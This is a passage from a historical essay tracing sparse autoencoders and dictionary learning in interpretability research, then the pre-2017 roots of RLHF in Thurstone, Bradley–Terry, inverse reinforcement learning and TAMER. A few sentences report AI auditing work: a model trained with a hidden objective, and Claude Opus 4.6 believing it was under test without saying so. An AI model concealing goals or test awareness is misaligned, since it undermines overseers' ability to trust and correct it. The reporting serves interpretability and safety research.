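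They described three ways to get such a list. Researchers could train models that have no superposition, they could take an ordinary model and find an overcomplete set of directions afterwards, or they could change the model slightly to make the directions easier to find. They called finding the directions afterwards a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem, and in the original text of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) they listed four difficulties with it:

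- Nobody knows how many features to look for.
- The features are not part of the model's visible structure of neurons and attention heads, so they are harder to connect to what those parts do.
- The computation is enormous. For a large model it might start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and look for a thousand times as many features as neurons.
- Training has already fixed the amount of superposition, and nothing in the later analysis reduces it.

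### Recovering known features

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took up this approach at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and posted interim results in December 2022. They too began with invented data, making each data vector a weighted sum of a few of 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Some directions were used more often than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the data, without giving it the directions.

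To measure success, they took each true direction, found the learned direction most similar to it, and averaged the similarities:

average over true directions g of [largest cosine similarity between g and any learned direction]

Cosine similarity is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost exactly when the penalty was within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. The dictionary could also be up to eight times larger than necessary with little loss in recovery. This partly solved the problem of not knowing how many features there are, because a researcher could guess high.

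The Conjecture team was slightly surprised by the result, because they had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. They noted that a textbook by John Wright and Yi Ma already contained a proof that L1 minimization can recover the true features. Their finding was therefore mostly practical. They showed that an easy method that needed little compute was good enough, at least on data that fitted its assumptions.

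The same post reported inconclusive results on a small six-layer language model. The team had no true features to compare against, so it looked at indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes found the same directions. They did in the invented data, but often did not in the language model. The team also reported "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in a model with 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing that number, because people read too much into it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. Sharkey also acknowledged scaling the L1 penalty in a way that made good settings harder to find, a problem Logan Smith noticed while working on the follow-up.

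### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published that follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in September 2023, with Sharkey supervising. They studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and worked mainly on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Their autoencoder used the same directions to detect features and to rebuild the activation vector, and it trained in under an hour on one graphics card.

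They scored the features with a method that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. GPT-4 takes passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The first five features from one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so even in a good dictionary some descriptions predict very little.

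Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 features from their dictionary with 150 from each of four alternatives:

- the dimensions of the residual stream, taken one at a time
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are least like a bell curve

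The autoencoder's features scored much higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. The researchers thought the scoring method might partly explain this, because features in late layers are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, and GPT-4 did not see that effect. ICA was also trained on less data because it ran too slowly. None of the four alternatives was an older sparse coding algorithm, so the comparison supports dictionary learning in general but does not show that autoencoders are better than the method Yun and colleagues had used.

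They also tested cause and effect. In one test the model read about Alice and Bob going to a store, where Alice gave a snack to someone, and had to supply the name "Bob". The researchers ran a second version with Vanessa in Bob's place and copied feature activations from the second run into the first. If feature j has activation c_j in the first run and c̄_j in the second, and f_j is its direction, copying a set of features changes the activation vector x to

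x + sum over copied features of (c̄_j − c_j)f_j

It took fewer dictionary features than PCA components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those of the Vanessa version. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty lacked this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But the dictionary loses information, so it could not fully reproduce the predictions. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of the smaller model with their reconstructions raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 25 to 40.

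### *Towards Monosemanticity*

On 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published Anthropic's own results. They chose a transformer with a single layer and studied its MLP, the part that processes each token's vector separately, which had 512 neurons. Their autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where x is the list of the 512 neurons' activations, f is the list of feature activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, and b_d and b_e are learned offsets. The columns of W_d are the features' directions and have length one. Training minimizes

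average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

This is the cost function of classical sparse coding. The team made two practical changes. They let W_e and W_d differ, which helps the encoder distinguish similar features. At four points during training, they also revived every unit that had been inactive for the last 12,500 steps by pointing it at a data vector that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

They trained on 8 billion activation vectors and built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The largest had 256 times as many features as the layer had neurons, so it was overcomplete. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 features.

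Bricken and colleagues checked in several ways whether the autoencoder's features were easier to interpret than the neurons. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored samples of features and neurons on a scale up to 14 without knowing which were which. Anthropic's model Claude wrote descriptions of features and neurons, then used them to predict which tokens each one made more likely. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for features and neurons that matched across the two models.

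| Check | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Median score from the blinded annotator (maximum 14) | 0 | 12 |
| Claude's accuracy at guessing promoted tokens (chance is 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second transformer | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The human scores cover only 162 features and neurons and depend on one author's judgment. But the other two checks support the same conclusion, and the annotator could not form a hypothesis about the median neuron.

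To test a feature's causal effect, the team removed it or held it at a high value and watched the model's output. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way, and the one that comes closest responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The team chose this feature because it was easy to test, but they reported that when they held features at a high value, the model's text generally matched their interpretations of those features.

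The team ran another control to check whether dictionary learning was finding patterns in the text instead of in the model. They randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new dictionary on its activations. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. The structure in the original dictionary must therefore have come partly from what the model had learned.

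Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's contribution to predicting text the dictionary preserved. They replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, then compared how much the model's predictions worsened with how much they worsened when the layer's output was removed. The dictionary with 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. They warned against taking these percentages at face value, because the last few percent may depend on a very large number of rare features.

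By comparing dictionaries of different sizes, the team found that one feature in a small dictionary can split into several more specific features in a larger one. They called this feature splitting, and the older work on language had not reported it. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Feature splitting makes a complete list of features harder to define, since a larger dictionary may keep dividing the same features.

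### What the authors said they owed

Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea". They traced the earliest mention they knew of in artificial neural networks to Arora and colleagues' work on word vectors, and named Olshausen's early algorithm and K-SVD as classic sparse coding methods. They claimed only to be the first, as far as they knew, to demonstrate superposition of features unambiguously in a neural network. After publication, they updated the web version with further connections that readers had pointed out, and thanked two people, one of them Trenton Bricken, for related work they had originally missed.

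The Conjecture post cites Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and several other works on sparse coding, and does not cite the paper by Yun and colleagues. Conjecture's researchers may not have known of it, but the omission makes the step from theory to language models look newer than it was.

Cunningham and colleagues cite that paper and describe their approach as similar. When they announced their own paper, a reader on the Alignment Forum observed that it seemed to have no section on related work and that most citations in its introduction were to other safety teams. The reader listed seven papers that the team might find relevant. One author replied that they had searched a fair amount, though perhaps not enough. They had concentrated on sparse coding and ways to decompose activations, and had found little beyond Yun and colleagues. The author had seen almost none of the seven papers and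 promised to add more background.

A later version cites three of them. Those three papers make networks sparse by changing their design or training, whereas Cunningham and colleagues analysed models that others had already trained, so none of the three was a direct precursor. The revised version still cites none of the work that applied sparse coding to word vectors, including Subramanian and colleagues' sparse autoencoder of 2018. This omission is more serious because that work is closer to the subject.

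In the best-known paper, published in 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the fullest account of where the method came from. They wrote that their decomposition "is not new", and listed Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang and Yun among their predecessors. They also credited Sharkey's team for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still treating them as one option among several. Olshausen himself commented on a draft.

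### Did "superposition" rename "entanglement"?

In early 2023, before either of that year's language-model papers appeared, the MIT interpretability researcher Stephen Casper argued that the alignment community had become isolated from the rest of machine learning and was repeating existing work under new names. One of Casper's main examples was the community's research on polysemanticity and superposition.

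According to Casper, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the same problem in 2012 as entanglement, in which a network mixes up the separate causes of what it observes. A large literature on disentanglement followed. In 2017, Olah and colleagues described neurons that respond to unrelated things, and in 2020 they called them "polysemantic", while barely engaging with that literature. Casper acknowledged that the discussion of related work had become much more thorough by 2022. But by then two groups were studying the same problem using different terms, and Casper reported being confused and held back by this.

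Casper also gave the technical example of SoLU, an activation function that Anthropic introduced in 2022. It makes the neurons in a layer compete so that each responds to fewer things. Competition between neurons was an old technique, and AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, used a version of it. Casper thought Anthropic's paper made the technique look more original than it was.

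Elhage and colleagues had already distinguished their question from that of disentanglement research. Researchers in that field usually train a model so that each dimension stands for one major factor, such as lighting or an object's rotation, and they often assume there are few such factors. Superposition concerns very many features that are rare and individually unimportant. Bricken and colleagues later wrote that disentanglement researchers typically look for as many factors as there are dimensions, whereas superposition implies that there are more features than dimensions.

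The geometry supports them, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons represent one concept along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts, so they are polysemantic, and one could fairly call the concepts entangled. But the two directions are perpendicular, so turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each concept its own axis. Adding a third concept creates superposition, because no choice of two axes can separate all three.

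Polysemanticity can occur even when superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues imagined a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and text in which four equally common contexts each determine a different next token. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of (3/4) × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts. Anthropic had also trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. The team therefore gave up on designing language models with neurons that each have one meaning, a strategy close to disentanglement, and looked for features after training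 instead.

The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. Its author wrote the post after two conversations with people who had assumed the terms meant the same thing, and called superposition "something novel and non-trivial".

The alignment researchers' idea of superposition had precedents. Arora and colleagues had used the word "superposition" for a similar idea in 2018, so the alignment researchers kept a mainstream term. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe had drawn the relevant distinctions in 1989, with examples that included a code for sixteen coloured shapes in four neurons. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) used those examples to separate two meanings of the older term "distributed representation". A representation can be distributed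 because it combines independent features, such as "red" and "square", or because it packs more items into a layer than there are neurons. Olah disclaimed any novelty and asked readers to send references to earlier work that made the same distinction.

Casper's criticism therefore applies to "polysemanticity", which describes a kind of entanglement that researchers had studied for years. It is much weaker for "superposition", which is a claim about the number of features that work on disentanglement did not usually make. It is less clear how much this difference matters in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer features than the layer had dimensions scored about as well for interpretability as overcomplete ones. The main benefit of the larger dictionaries was that they reconstructed the activations more accurately.

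Some readers of Casper's post defended reinvention. One argued that groups often use different terms for the same topic, that nobody can read everything, and that starting afresh can help a field move on. This reader thought Casper needed cases in which someone had claimed a result as new when a particular earlier paper already contained it. That is a reasonable standard for alleging relabelling, and the SoLU example only partly meets it, because using an old idea in a new setting is not the same as repeating a result. But Casper's complaint about wasted effort still applies, since two groups can each do original work and lose time because neither reads the other. Other commenters agreed with Casper, and one saw the same habit of reinvention in alignment research on learning human values.

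Casper was a critic from within the field, and two years later joined Sharkey and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind to write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

### The verdict on sparse autoencoders

Defining the core idea as "training an overcomplete sparse autoencoder on a transformer's activations" would give the later authors too much credit, because that definition includes their choices.

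A fairer definition of the idea is using dictionary learning to find directions that people can name in a trained language model. By that definition, alignment researchers did not originate it. Yun and colleagues published this outside the alignment community in 2021, and Subramanian and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors three years earlier.

Alignment researchers gave a reason for wanting a complete dictionary and showed in small networks how the features it is meant to find could arise. They then built dictionaries that were certainly overcomplete, tested what the features do inside the model, and measured how much of a layer the dictionary leaves out. Yun and colleagues had reported no such tests or measurements. The alignment researchers mostly acknowledged the earlier work they drew on, although some of their papers omitted the word-vector research.

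Alignment researchers may also have sped up the work, but how much depends on what others would have done without them. Several alignment teams were working on the problem at once. When the Conjecture post appeared, an Anthropic researcher replied that Anthropic had been working on very similar things, also with autoencoders. Sharkey later estimated that the post had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. The estimate is small mostly because another alignment team was so close, so it is little help in judging how long mainstream researchers would have taken.

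Outside the alignment community, the strongest candidates to develop the method further were Yun and colleagues, who had a working dictionary and one of the inventors of sparse coding on their team. Nothing obvious prevented them from adding causal tests or a larger dictionary. But Bricken and colleagues' history of the method mentions no one outside the alignment community who took it further on transformers between 2021 and 2023. That history comes from an interested party and may have gaps. Even so, it suggests that alignment researchers most likely sped up the method's development, though nobody has measured by how much.

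## Do sparse autoencoders beat the older methods, and have they proved useful?

If K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, works as well as a sparse autoencoder for interpreting a language model's activations, then alignment researchers deserve credit for applying dictionary learning to these models at scale, but much less for choosing autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues considered the classical algorithms in 2023 and gave two reasons for not using them. They thought they needed very large datasets to capture the features of a model trained on varied text, and autoencoders handle such datasets easily. They also worried that classical algorithms might be "too strong". These algorithms search for the best code for each activation vector, which a layer of a neural network cannot do, so they might recover features that the model cannot access.

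### Reviving K-SVD

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted K-SVD to language-model activations in *DB-KSVD*. K-SVD alternates between finding a sparse code for each data vector and updating the dictionary's directions, and they sped up both steps. Earlier fast versions had handled hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples, but this work required thousands of dimensions and millions of samples.

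To find codes they used matching pursuit. It picks the direction d that has the largest dot product with r, the part of the data vector still unexplained, and subtracts that direction's share:

r ← r − (r · d)d

The subtraction lowers the dot product of r with any other direction d_i by (r · d)(d · d_i). If the algorithm has stored the dot products between all pairs of directions in advance, it can update its list by subtracting these amounts instead of comparing the new r with every direction again. Finding a code then usually takes less than a millisecond.

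The original K-SVD updates one direction at a time, because each update depends on the one before. Double-Batch KSVD updates a group of directions at once, one per processor, and then shares the results. This makes it mathematically a different algorithm, but Valentin and colleagues found that it needed few extra rounds. It is called "double-batch" because it also processes the data in batches, so the dataset doesn't have to fit in the computer's memory.

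DB-KSVD takes 8 minutes to produce a dictionary for a language model. Stanford AI Lab extrapolates from shorter runs that a naive version of K-SVD would need over 30 days.

The team then compared its dictionaries with sparse autoencoders on SAEBench, a set of tests that Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. One test measures how well a few features predict a known concept. Another measures how well a short description captures what activates a feature. A third measures absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "short" because another feature already covers that word.

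DB-KSVD was competitive with the autoencoders on all six of the SAEBench metrics that the team used. The team worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and got similar results on a smaller language model and two image models. An extension of DB-KSVD did better on some metrics by borrowing an idea from recent autoencoders called Matryoshka, in which small dictionaries sit inside larger ones and must work on their own.

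This mostly answers the objection about scale, except for the largest dictionaries. The stored table has an entry for every pair of directions, so a dictionary of 16 million directions, the size OpenAI reached in 2024, would need 256 trillion entries. Data is also a limit. Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, the number of samples needed grows at least with the square of the number of directions. Doubling the dictionary would then take at least four times the data, whichever algorithm learns it.

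Classical methods may still be too strong, in that they may find features the model doesn't use. A feature can predict a concept well and have a clear description even if no later layer uses it. To settle this, researchers would have to find features that K-SVD captures and autoencoders miss, change them inside the model, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Valentin and colleagues conclude that autoencoders find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem, because a very different method did about as well. Stanford AI Lab adds that both may be close to the theoretical limit. That is plausible, but both methods assume that an activation vector is a sparse sum of fixed directions. If that assumption is wrong, they could produce similar results and still misdescribe the model.

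### The amortisation gap

Statisticians call an autoencoder's one-pass encoding amortised inference, because the work done in training is spread over every later use. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) studied the amortisation gap, the difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible sparse codes. They proved that this gap can't be zero when the features outnumber the dimensions and two or more features can be active together.

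The three directions in a plane from the earlier example illustrate the proof. They add up to zero, so d_1 = −d_2 − d_3. Suppose that one or two of them are active at a time, with positive weights. Full sparse inference recovers every such code. In a sparse autoencoder, the unit for d_1 takes the dot product of the input with a learned vector w and replaces negative results with zero. To report the weight of d_1 correctly both when it is alone and when it has a partner, the unit needs

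w · d_1 = 1, w · d_2 = 0 and w · d_3 = 0

But if the last two are zero, w · d_1 must also be zero, because d_1 is minus the sum of the other two. No choice of w works. Replacing negative results with zero doesn't help, because it leaves the value unchanged whenever the unit is supposed to be active.

The proof shows that a gap exists but not how big it is. O'Neill and Klindt measured it on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true and recovered weights. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, classical sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the autoencoder. It also did better across nearly all the combinations of features, dimensions and sparsity they tried, especially where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible.

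These conditions favoured sparse coding because the data really were sparse sums of fixed directions. The autoencoders were also the basic kind, with an L1 penalty, and O'Neill and Klindt left comparison with newer kinds to future work.

O'Neill and Klindt also tested a real language model, GPT-2 Small, comparing a standard encoder with one that had an extra hidden layer. Both had 16,896 features and used about 40 at a time. The larger encoder cut the reconstruction error from 0.062 to 0.051, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of 200 features from each encoder and used them to predict which passages would activate each feature. The descriptions worked about equally well for both encoders, so a stronger encoder need not produce less readable features. The experiment did not test whether GPT-2 uses these features. O'Neill and Klindt think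 Bricken and colleagues were too cautious on that point, since a transformer's activations result from many rounds of computation and may well contain things that a single simple layer could not extract.

Sparse coding clearly outperformed sparse autoencoders on synthetic data, but DB-KSVD only matched them on real activations. Perhaps real activations are not exact sparse sums, in which case a better search for the exact code gains little. Matching pursuit, the search DB-KSVD uses, is also fairly crude, since it never revises the weight of a direction it has already chosen.

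Later researchers have tried to combine the benefits of both approaches. In 2025, Valérie Costa and colleagues built matching pursuit into the encoder. Their autoencoder is still trained in the usual way, but it finds codes much as signal-processing engineers did in the 1990s.

### What each encoder assumes

Encoders also differ in which concepts they can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what each common type assumes about how a model stores concepts.

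A ReLU unit is active for every vector on one side of a flat boundary, so it can represent a single concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest activations, so whether a unit is active depends on how its activation compares with the others. This lets the encoder separate concepts by their angle, but it uses the same number of units for every input.

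| Encoder | Can separate concepts without a flat boundary | Can use more units for some concepts than others |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | No | Yes |
| TopK | Yes, if they differ in angle | No |

Language models seem to contain concepts that break these assumptions. Researchers have found models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts, such as whether a statement is true, seem to need only one. Hindupur and colleagues found that the standard autoencoders missed concepts that violated their assumptions, in both synthetic data and real activations. They designed a new encoder, SpaDE, that recovered some of the missed concepts.

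Researchers who switch encoders may therefore see different concepts in the same model. This makes it harder to treat any one dictionary as the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for. It also means that the choice of encoder mattered, even if autoencoders as a group do no better than K-SVD on average.

### Scaling up in 2024

The researchers who adopted sparse autoencoders had counted on scaling them up, and in 2024 they showed that the method could be applied to commercial models. Anthropic (2024) first used a four-layer model to study how to divide a computing budget when training autoencoders. In May it published dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and images, and others to flattery, deception and insecure code. When the team held the bridge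 feature at a high value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

In June, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. They used Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse design to avoid shrinkage. Google DeepMind then released autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 2 models, so researchers without a large computing budget could study them too.

The dictionaries still lost a lot of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that many people outside the field did not realize how large such losses were, because most papers reported them on a scale that made them look small.

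Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, removing a layer's output raises it to 10.0, and replacing that output with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 2.4. The autoencoder has then preserved 95% of the layer's contribution. But a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so two models whose losses differ by 0.4 may have been trained with very different amounts of compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting a single autoencoder usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Gao broadly agreed in a reply, but added that reconstruction was not all that mattered, because researchers also want features they can explain.

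### The negative results of 2025

The harder test was whether the features helped with a practical task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported results on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests not seen in training. An ordinary linear probe, trained on labelled examples, did almost perfectly. Detectors built from a few autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar requests, though training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one of its tools.

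Other groups found much the same. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on 113 datasets. They included cases where they expected autoencoder features to help most, such as those with few examples, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. The features sometimes gave the best result on an individual dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and picking the best method for each dataset gave no consistent improvement.

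AxBench, a benchmark from Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford, compared sparse autoencoders with other methods at detecting concepts and at steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random passage containing the concept above a random passage without it. Autoencoder features scored about 0.70 on average, against 0.94 for a direction found by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other method tested, and the autoencoders ranked near the bottom.

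The AxBench comparison was partly a test of feature descriptions, because Wu and colleagues had picked each feature by its automatically written description. When they used labelled examples to pick the feature instead, the detection score rose to about 0.92. This closed most of the gap, but it gave up the advantage of not needing labelled examples. Choosing features better also improved steering. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that the features that respond most to a concept are often not the ones that make a model write about it. Filtering out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Belinkov was helping to improve the newcomers' method two years after complaining that they ignored earlier research.

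### What the defenders claimed

The strongest defence of autoencoders was that these benchmarks tested the wrong thing. If researchers already know which concept they want and have labelled examples, a method that uses the labels should win. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This fits the original argument for a complete list of features.

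Sparse autoencoders can also help when nobody has the right labels. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier mostly learned to detect gender. The researchers then read descriptions of the features it relied on and removed the ones related to gender. On biographies where gender no longer predicted the job, accuracy rose from about 62% to 88%, and retraining raised it to 93%. Neither step used examples of male nurses or female professors. Because the researchers already knew that gender was the problem, the experiment is better evidence that autoencoders can help remove an unwanted cue than that they can help discover one.

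A 2025 experiment at Anthropic came closer to real discovery. Researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. But they could also search the model's training data, so the experiment does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team had gone further and given up its earlier goal of ambitious reverse-engineering. It was instead working directly on safety problems and measuring whether its methods helped, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

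### Where the method stands in late 2026

Sparse autoencoders are still in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them in June as a valuable tool and reported work on a version that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation. But Barez and colleagues list several persistent problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change when training starts from a different random point. The last problem makes it harder to treat a dictionary as a list of the model's own concepts.

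Sparse autoencoders also have new competitors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sparse code with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The method is still an autoencoder, but it owes much less to sparse coding because it has no dictionary.

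A more basic challenge came from researchers who went back to studying individual neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had worked with Olah on the image-model circuit that introduced superposition, and now thinks the circuit showed ordinary generalization. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one function and how much weak activity is included.

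Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea in more detail at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata also works. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of a newer Qwen model's neuron activations on each run, its loss rose by only 2.9%, although by Bushnaq's argument even a small rise can hide a sizeable drop in ability. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of the neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier than telling apart closely related passages.

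In the applications that Shone and Dunlap tested in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features share this weakness, but neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training.

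Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team had also moved away from trying to decompose models completely. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. It changed focus partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes inspecting their activations more urgent.

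Alignment researchers were therefore right that people would need to look inside language models, and sparse autoencoders gave them a workable way to start. But such large dictionaries were built mainly to produce a complete list of features, which they have not done, and two of the leading teams no longer treat full decomposition as their main goal. If Cammarata is right about superposition, that would hurt the alignment community's record more, because the argument for overcomplete dictionaries was a more original contribution than the autoencoder itself.

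## How did machines learn from human preferences before 2017?

RLHF, the second of the three ideas, usually works in three steps. People compare a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. The central idea is to replace a reward written by a programmer with a learned model of people's judgments. Paul Christiano and colleagues made the approach well known in 2017. By then, psychologists had known for ninety years how to turn comparisons into scores, and several machine-learning groups had trained agents on judgments of their behaviour, though those judgments often came from a program instead of a person.

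### Turning comparisons into scores

People find it hard to give consistent marks out of ten, but easier to say which of two things is better. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, showed how to build a scale from such comparisons. Thurstone assumed that each item has a fixed score, but that a person's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. The person chooses whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions of two items vary independently with standard deviation σ, the probability of choosing the first is

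P(1 over 2) = Φ((s_1 − s_2)/(σ√2))

where s_1 and s_2 are the scores and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z. If people split evenly between two items, the scores are equal. The more lopsided the split, the further apart they are.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that gives similar probabilities and is easier to compute. In its modern form it is

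P(1 over 2) = exp(s_1) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_1 − s_2)))

If two options have scores of 3 and 2, the chance that the first is preferred is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)) ≈ 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) ≈ 73%. Scores of 13 and 12 give the same result, because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 raises the chance to 95%. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used this model to rank chess players in 1929, before it became known as the Bradley–Terry model.

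The best-fitting scores are the ones that make people's actual choices as likely as possible, which is the same as minimizing the sum of −ln P over all the choices. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first option and 1.31 if the person picks the second, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one. The scores can also come from a function with adjustable weights, such as a reward model. The same procedure trains the function, which can then score items that nobody has compared.

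### Learning a reward from demonstrations

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. An expert demonstrates a task, and the algorithm looks for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour the best choice. In a common version, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as a car's speed or whether it has hit a pedestrian. The algorithm finds the best policy for its current weights, adjusts the weights so that the demonstration scores higher than that policy, and repeats. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. Russell later became a leading advocate of alignment research, but in 2000 he and Ng presented the method as a way to model human and animal learning and to build agents that learn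 from experts.

Learning from demonstrations fails when people can recognize good behaviour but cannot produce it. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) gave the examples of flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, and operating robots with too many moving parts for a simple set of controls. Even when the demonstrations are good, an agent that learns only from them cannot improve on the expert because it cannot get feedback on new behaviour, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) noted in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

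### TAMER

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted people who could not program to be able to train an agent by approving or disapproving of its actions. Earlier, two groups had used clicker training, an animal-training technique, on robotic and simulated dogs, and a program called Cobot had learned from users' approval in an online social world. Cobot treated that approval as an ordinary reward, whereas Knox and Stone's system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learned to predict people's approval.

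The trainer watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals, for example by pressing a button. At each moment the agent does the following:

1. It checks whether the trainer has sent a signal since the last step.
2. If so, it compares the signal with the one its model predicted for its last action and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If not, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or may simply be satisfied.
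3. It predicts the signal for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

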